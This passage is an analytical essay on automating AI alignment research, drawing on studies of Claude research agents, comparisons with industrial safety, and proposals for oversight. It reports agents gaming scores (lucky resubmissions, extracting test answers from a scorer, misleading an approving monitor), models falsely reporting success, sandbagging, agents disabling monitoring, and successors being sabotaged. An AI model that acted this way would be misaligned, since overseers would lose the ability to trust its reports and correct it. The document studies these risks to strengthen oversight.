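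1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five other agents read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
3. AI monitors read the agent's program. They reject it if it uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or doesn't match the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
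5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.
6. The agents return to step 2, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

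They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average is 57%. If the result on any one benchmark doesn't improve, the method scores zero.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
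| Deception | Stating something the model has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
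| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could have found tricks that worked only on these benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues ran further tests. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also persisted when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also used Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. Petri is the most convincing of these tests because nobody used its results to choose the methods. But a Claude model ran and judged the audit, so it may share blind spots with the Claude agents.

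The Petri results are also a reason to doubt the last part of the improvement. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. Prompt injection scores followed a similar pattern. The winning method beat the mid-ranked one on the score the agents were trying to raise, but did little or no better in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, which is too few to explain the pattern.

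All ten winning methods also made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the study's check on general ability because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, by 82% to 68% on deception and by 67% to 10% on jailbreaks. The agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, costs roughly $130, less than a researcher's pay for one hour.

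The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see a score, change their method and try again about 150 times, while the researchers submitted each idea without seeing a result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score were typically three points, the best score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size could account for half the difference on deception, but not for the difference on jailbreaks.

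A fair comparison would give the researchers the same loop and number of attempts as Claude. Anthropic treats the result mainly as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

Human starting ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others, and both sets of runs reached similar scores. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea made the early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents still depended on human research, because every run began with a survey of it. The results suggest only that one more human suggestion about how to raise the score adds little once people have set the benchmarks.

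In a trial closer to what an AI company would do, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But in this trial Sonnet 5 was working to improve the audit score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence better.

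People kept two of the four abilities almost entirely. They set the goal by choosing the benchmarks, and they could stop a half-hour training run without harming anything. Knowing the state of the research was harder because the agents produced 1,601 short papers, which would take one person about 270 hours to read at ten minutes each. Whether the research stayed on target depended on how well the benchmarks represented that target.

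### How agents gamed the score

Some agents tried to raise the score without improving the model. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plan. A few attempts involved more than one of these.

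Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. But the 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that made the final judgment about them.

Agents in an earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, cheated in more inventive ways. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the stronger model as close as possible to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. The score is

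performance gap recovered = (accuracy reached − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

A method's score is the share of the accuracy gap it closes between the weak model and the stronger model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the stronger model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

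Human guidance did help in this study. Agents made faster progress and reached a higher final score when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they settled on a few similar approaches. In the August study, researchers supplied complete methods instead of broad directions, and the agents ran on a newer model and began with a literature survey. Any of these differences could explain why guidance mattered in this study but not in the August one.

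Wen and colleagues had kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach and tried to remove obvious shortcuts. The agents still found several:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so they could ignore the weak model.
- On programming problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result.
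- They extracted test answers from the scoring program by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely low, because the agents rationed their submissions under higher limits. Some shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on test problems chosen to differ from the training problems. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the main result and recommended testing every method on entirely new datasets.

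The researchers had mixed results when they tested the methods in other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second one failed on programming. When they tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected their implementation was partly to blame.

### A better score from fewer honest answers

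An agent can also follow every rule and still improve the wrong thing. One of the benchmarks in the August study was MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. The test first puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, and then asks it about the same fact in neutral terms (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). The response under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, and the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Declining to answer doesn't count as a lie, so it doesn't lower the score.

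Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds a training method that makes a model evasive.

| Responses to 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 20 |
| Evasive | 15 | 75 |
| Lies | 45 | 5 |
| Honesty score | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The method closes 89% of the gap, more than the winning method for deception in the August study, but the model now gives honest answers half as often. This is an improvement if the purpose was only to stop the model from lying, but a failure if people wanted it to tell the truth.

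Some obvious checks could miss the change. A held-out benchmark would miss it if it also gave credit for evasion. The August check on general ability could miss it too, because it tests knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following but never puts the model under pressure to lie. An over-refusal check, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests, would catch a model that had become evasive about everything, but perhaps not one that was evasive only under pressure. The simplest reliable check is to count honest answers as well as lies, because the number of honest answers falls from 40 to 20.

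Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with jailbreaks. In a side experiment, agents worked on a single benchmark that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. Methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed, so without the check the highest scores would have gone to nearly useless models. In the worst case, a trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

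Using several benchmarks also helps. When agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one. The held-out result alone would have made the method look broadly effective, but the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap on two other benchmarks for the same failure. Somebody had to think of including those benchmarks, as with the check for refusals.

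### Where no benchmark decides

A lot of alignment research has no score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that automating this research is most dangerous on tasks that have no clear standard for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because people then miss the errors.

The most important example is deciding whether a new model is safe to use. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Even when the experiments are good, researchers still have to judge how much the results reveal about the new model.

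The argument then depends on how companies train agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, agents learn to produce it. Looking right is nearly the same as being right when people judge well, but when they judge badly, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might store a test for hidden aims in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

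In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in alignment research the first clear sign of one might be a dangerous model that is already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine individually correct results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and that ten studies look for signs of misalignment. An aligned model passes every study, while a misaligned one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.1%.

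Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case even a misaligned model would pass them all. After ten passes, the chance that the model is misaligned is about 9%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would barely change that figure. The assumption acts like the pressure sensor that two safeguards share. Agents with the same training are likely to share many assumptions.

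Human researchers share assumptions and miss errors too. The claim that automated research would be worse is a reasoned prediction that nobody has yet measured. Bowkis and colleagues do point to worrying habits in current models. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models overselling sloppy work, based on the experience of an author who often gives them tasks that are hard to check. Because people noticed them, these cases are evidence that models produce misleading work, but not that it gets past careful reviewers.

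Wen and colleagues' experience suggests the opposite. They spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. However, their agents' work could be scored, and they expect ideas to become harder to verify if researchers reward agents only for results.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. A company could train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but it couldn't directly measure whether the skill had done so. Or it could break a difficult judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Some of the smaller judgments would still be hard, and nobody has a good method for recombining them when their errors are correlated. A practical first step would be to test agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended, so that the answers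 are known but the agents haven't seen them.

### How far people can check each kind of work

The categories in *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) help separate the parts of alignment research that agents can already do from those that people can't yet check. Empirical research is running experiments for a given idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research is working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work is making a particular model more aligned, for example by improving its training data.

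| Kind of work | Example | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Finding a training method that reduces lying on a benchmark | Repeat the experiment and use new tests |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether an evasive answer counts as honest | Argue about it, since no score settles the question |
| Direct work | Writing training data for the next model | Test the finished model, as far as good measures exist |

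Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks as conceptual work, although the same researchers often both design a benchmark and run the experiments. Under this division, the August agents automated empirical research and, in the trial with Claude Opus 4.8, some direct work. People did most of the conceptual work. They chose the ten failures and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark.

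People can check direct work by testing the model it produces, but those tests are only as good as the conceptual work behind them. Screening the training data is not enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that harmful data can pass safety screening.

Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate empirical alignment research without special effort, because doing so takes nearly the same skills as automating AI research in general. If so, work on what to measure is more valuable, since agents will soon be able to improve almost any number people give them.

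The division may also explain why two studies seem to conflict. Human ideas made no difference to the August agents, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in October, found that people still play a pivotal role in research with agents, especially in forming ideas. Its task was to create benchmarks. People's ideas may add little when the score is fixed but a great deal when the task is to decide what to score.

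*Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces HackBench, a benchmark of how well agents can find reward hacks, and reports that current research agents do this poorly. This result is relevant to the August study, which relied on AI monitors to find cheating.

HackBench covers one skill. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that the field needs a large benchmark for safety research as a whole. Existing benchmarks are narrow; AuditBench, for example, tests techniques for auditing models. A broad benchmark could show researchers which tasks they can hand to which model, and give companies a reason to compete on safety research as they now do on general ability. It would mostly cover tasks whose results are easy to verify. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to choose which numbers are worth improving.

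### Slow experiments and unwilling agents

The August agents could make about 150 attempts at each failure because every training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues are concerned that alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether the improvements last when a company later trains the model extensively for other tasks.

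Neither Anthropic study let agents decide which problems were worth solving. A company could let agents make that choice too, but no score would show that they had chosen badly, because a failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Agents could report steady progress on known failures while an unnoticed one got worse.

Both studies also used agents that mostly tried to do what the researchers asked. Even the agents that cheated did so to get a high score. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately left sabotage out of their study, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent with a different goal could do the research badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

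According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently disclosed that it had caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. The news site Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" about this behaviour. OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging.

A benchmark for safety research could help by showing that a model does much worse on safety tasks than on equally difficult tasks of other kinds. But this works only if the model often underperforms on purpose. A model that deliberately failed one task in a hundred would lower its average score by at most one percentage point, which is less than the random variation in a 200-question test.

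## Whether the industrial record applies to AI

An AI system might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which refinery controllers don't do. This is a good reason to doubt that industrial experience applies to AI. But most of the industrial failures came from shared sensors, untested combinations and staff who were out of practice. These problems don't depend on intent, and AI companies can have all of them too.

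In industry, automation improved control most reliably when people could state and measure the goal, engineers had tested the system across its design range, the safeguards were independent, the system had a safe state, and someone could still step in. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each of these five conditions holds for AI.

| Condition | AI monitoring | Alignment research by agents |
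|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Partly: rule-breaking is easier to define than what a user wanted | Yes for benchmarks, no for deciding whether a model is safe |
| Tested design range | Weakly: every new model changes what the monitor has to catch | Weakly: the models that matter most don't exist yet |
| Independent safeguards | Weakly: monitor and agent are often similar models | Weakly: studies share methods and assumptions |
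| Safe state | Mostly: people can stop most agents without harm | Mostly: research can wait |
| Someone who can step in | Partly: people can stop agents but can't read all their work | Partly, and less as agents do more |

### Goals that people can measure

A refinery's temperature target is a number, and a thermometer shows whether the controller is meeting it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how close it comes to being this easy to check. In the easiest kind, researchers try to improve a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary experimental science, they have to interpret their results but can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual work, such as an overall argument that a model is safe, people can only think and argue about the answer.

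Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, partly because people have a good record of judging work in physics and biology. Disagreements in philosophy and politics last much longer, so human judgment is a weaker check on conceptual work. Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. This could work, but researchers can test a checking method only on questions whose answers they can find out, and they have to assume it works on the others.

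Carlsmith also distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the work properly. They have less such evidence about an AI agent, so the same paper needs stricter checking if an agent wrote it.

Some results are easy to check no matter who produced them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give mathematical proofs as an example. OpenAI's agents wrote far more about the fluid-flow problem than anyone could read, but a computer could verify the final proof, so nobody had to read it all. Monitoring has no equivalent, because a program can check whether an agent opened a forbidden file but not whether the agent did what its user meant.

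### Tests that a model may recognise

A valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. They add that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Testing is less reliable if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned model would misbehave in 5% of tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises one, its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 is 61%. Researchers would then need about ten times as many tests to be as likely to catch it as if it recognised none. If it recognises every test,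 it will pass them all, however many researchers run.

AI companies can at least run a lot of tests. Showing that a reactor's shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 uses without a failure. At their recent rate of unexpected shutdowns, American reactors would need about 700 years to reach that number. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at any one time, so an AI company could run that many trials fairly quickly.

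Companies can also log an agent's work, replay an incident from any point, and change one detail to see whether the outcome changes. Accident investigators can run such tests only in a simulator. Automated monitors don't tire, and staff can test new ones on old transcripts.

However, these trials cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Their results also apply mainly to the model tested. A plant may use the same controller for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months and must then gather much of the evidence again.

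### Safeguards within the agents' reach

AI agents can sometimes get around their monitors, whereas the liquid in a refinery vessel can't switch off the high-level alarm. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring". They also warn that a monitor might collude with the agents it oversees.

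A monitor that works as intended may still share the faults of the agent it checks. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI therefore creates false confidence. Checking costs firms less, so they count more work as verified, but the errors that both models miss remain. Catalini and colleagues drew this conclusion from an economic model and didn't measure how often real monitors and agents make the same mistakes.

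Errors can also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each agent helps show that its successor is safe, in the hope that each model is only slightly more capable than the one that checks it. This could go wrong through what Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences its successor's training or sabotages the successor's tests, so that the company deploys a more capable model with the same fault.

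Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of being misaligned without anyone noticing, and every later model inherits the misalignment. The chance that the tenth model is misaligned is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A separate check that catches half of these cases in each generation would reduce it to about 22%.

Industrial automation has no close parallel to AI models designing their successors, because a refinery's controller doesn't design its replacement. Companies have one protection, because they can keep earlier models and go back to one. But they first have to discover the fault and work out which model it began with.

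### Stopping the work and doing it by hand

Most AI research can stop without danger, unlike a power grid or an aircraft, but continuing it without agents is harder. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If human and agent workdays were equally productive, people working alone could keep up about 15% of the research. They probably aren't equally productive, so this is only a rough estimate.

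A low figure matters less for research than for a brewery, because delaying an experiment doesn't keep a customer waiting. It is more serious for oversight, because if the monitors failed while the agents kept running, people could read only a tiny share of the agents' work. The obvious remedy is to make agents stop automatically when their monitor fails, just as a spring closes a valve that loses its air supply.

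Catalini and colleagues argue that people's ability to check AI will decline, for two reasons. Experts learn their judgment by doing routine work, so firms that automate this work also remove the training for future experts (the "Missing Junior Loop"). And whenever existing experts correct a machine, they create training data that helps automate more of their own work (the "Codifier's Curse").

The first reason resembles Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators. The trial in which software developers learned less with an AI assistant gives it some support. Catalini and colleagues also cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer junior jobs today could mean fewer experts later, but the study didn't measure workers' ability to check AI.

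Their model of checking costs is also sensitive to an assumption about pay. In simplified form, it is

cost of a check = expert's pay × time until the result is known / expert's experience

Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, which makes each check more expensive as experience grows. If an expert with twice the usual experience earns three times the usual pay, each check costs 50% more, but at one and a half times the usual pay, it costs 25% less. The effect of waiting for results doesn't depend on that assumption about pay, and it applies directly to alignment research, because some mistakes may become visible only after a company has put a model to use.

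### Whether to hand over the research

Carlsmith's main argument for automating alignment research is that safety work will fall behind if AI speeds up work on capabilities while safety depends on a small number of people. The aim is an AI system that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. This should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). People could evaluate the research as it proceeds and step in when they found a problem, so they would be on the loop. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of success, but it could fail because the AI agents sabotage the work, because there are too few expert examples to train them on, or because companies don't give it enough time and money.

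Pistillo and colleagues are more worried about how the handover is proceeding. In their account, companies first let agents carry out research, then review it, and finally make the decisions. The first stage is nearly complete. Agents "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads a task when it does most of the work while a person supervises and approves the result. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues argue that handing over these decisions would be especially dangerous, because a misaligned choice of research direction is harder to notice than harmful code.

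They also explain why the pressure to automate grows as people do less. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of human work and the machines' time is negligible. Automating the first ten hours makes the project 11% faster. When only 20 hours remain, automating ten of them doubles its speed. So the last tasks people keep, which are likely to be the important decisions, delay the project most.

The companies accept much of this diagnosis. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people could lose practical control over AI development, and Anthropic's statement that misalignment could compound as models build their successors. The companies respond that safety work has to keep pace with AI-driven progress, partly by using agents, and that people still make the major decisions. People do make those decisions today, but that is a weak guarantee that they will in the future. Anthropic is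 considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

Some people who expect to rely on automated research are unsure that it will succeed. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving AI. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, also wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

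Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, is more pessimistic. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said at the start that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In one method, which Irving helped develop, two AI models argue against each other and a person judges which is right. The idea is that a flaw is easier to recognise when an opponent points it out.

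Irving's optimism has limits. In his paper with Bowkis, he treats correlated errors as an unsolved problem for such methods. Carlsmith gives another reason for doubt. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't judge new string theory research, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI models debate it. Human experts might be in the same position with research far beyond their level. Carlsmith thinks the more immediate task of judging work at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier.

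The industrial record gives Irving some support, because better instruments have helped people check things they couldn't see. A display of how close the water was to boiling would have helped the crew at Three Mile Island. But unlike a thermometer, an AI model trained on human approval might learn to persuade people, so industrial experience can't settle this part of the dispute.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

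Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of research instead of the research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before they notify the team. The team then has to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to answer. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must understand how it was done and why. The team doesn't have to explain things about neural networks that nobody in the field understands.

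If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work in question until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures lead to stricter limits on the whole unit, but individuals aren't punished.

The chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of work that would fail. With 22 audits, the chance is 90% if f is 10%, but only 20% if f is 1%. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous gap.

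Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of this size would take two outside auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours of their time, plus 150 hours of the company's, excluding time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, which a large AI company can easily afford. Finding enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the company for work may be harder.

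A more basic objection is that competence is hard to test. Staff may memorise answers, and a fluent speaker may seem to understand more than a nervous one. Short notice and follow-up questions should help, and the pilot would require two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but not that people who pass are better at noticing faults. A company could test whether they are by planting faults in the agents' work and comparing how many each team finds. A team that understands its work can also make errors of scientific judgment, which the audit doesn't count as failures.

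No AI company has tried these audits, so the evidence for them is indirect. Nuclear operators must pass licensing examinations, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits might therefore improve oversight even if the grades are imperfect.

### Unlike monitors and practice without AI

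The engineering evidence is stronger for using monitors that differ from the agents and from one another. It includes the shared failures at nuclear plants and the X-29's two kinds of flight controller. For AI, the second monitor could be a model from another company or a simple program that checks network traffic.

A company can measure how different two monitors are by planting faults and counting how many both miss. Suppose it plants 200 faults and each monitor misses 20. If the misses were independent, the monitors would have about two in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is 0.5, as in the example with two code reviewers.

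In the experiments with operators, people who often returned to manual work kept their skills better, which gives some support to regular practice without AI. Nobody has shown that such practice works for people who supervise AI agents. Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice to replace the experience that junior staff no longer get. AI companies are well placed to provide it because they can give reviewers old transcripts with known faults. Like Bainbridge's simulators, though, these transcripts can't include a fault that nobody has thought of.

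### Limits on the pace of the handover

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions agents may never make and how much computing power they can use for experiments without asking permission. Neither disclosure is itself a limit, but a company could turn the second into a cap on computing power. This would resemble the spending cap that made the worst results in the beer game much less costly. Software should enforce the cap, which it did not do for Knight Capital's position limit.

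A company could also limit how many agents it runs based on how many reviewers it has. Southwest's and Waymo's experiences are good evidence that such a limit can help, and that a company should set it before it is under pressure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which he called an experiment. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, would require a delay before AI research and development.

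Two weeks is long enough to be useful. Anthropic's staff usually review a transcript in less time than that, so they have time to act on what they find in the first days of use. The two weeks may also interrupt the misalignment cycle, because a new model can't immediately help build a more capable successor. If staff can use the model for safety research in the meantime, that work gets a short head start.

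But 14 days is too short to reveal a fault that appears only after months of use. At the August rate of review, people would read only about 100 transcripts in that time. A fixed wait also doesn't require staff to find out anything specific before it ends. The AI Security Institute set conditions for restarting its paused evaluations. Anthropic could likewise require the new model to pass specified tests and give someone outside the research team the authority to extend the wait.
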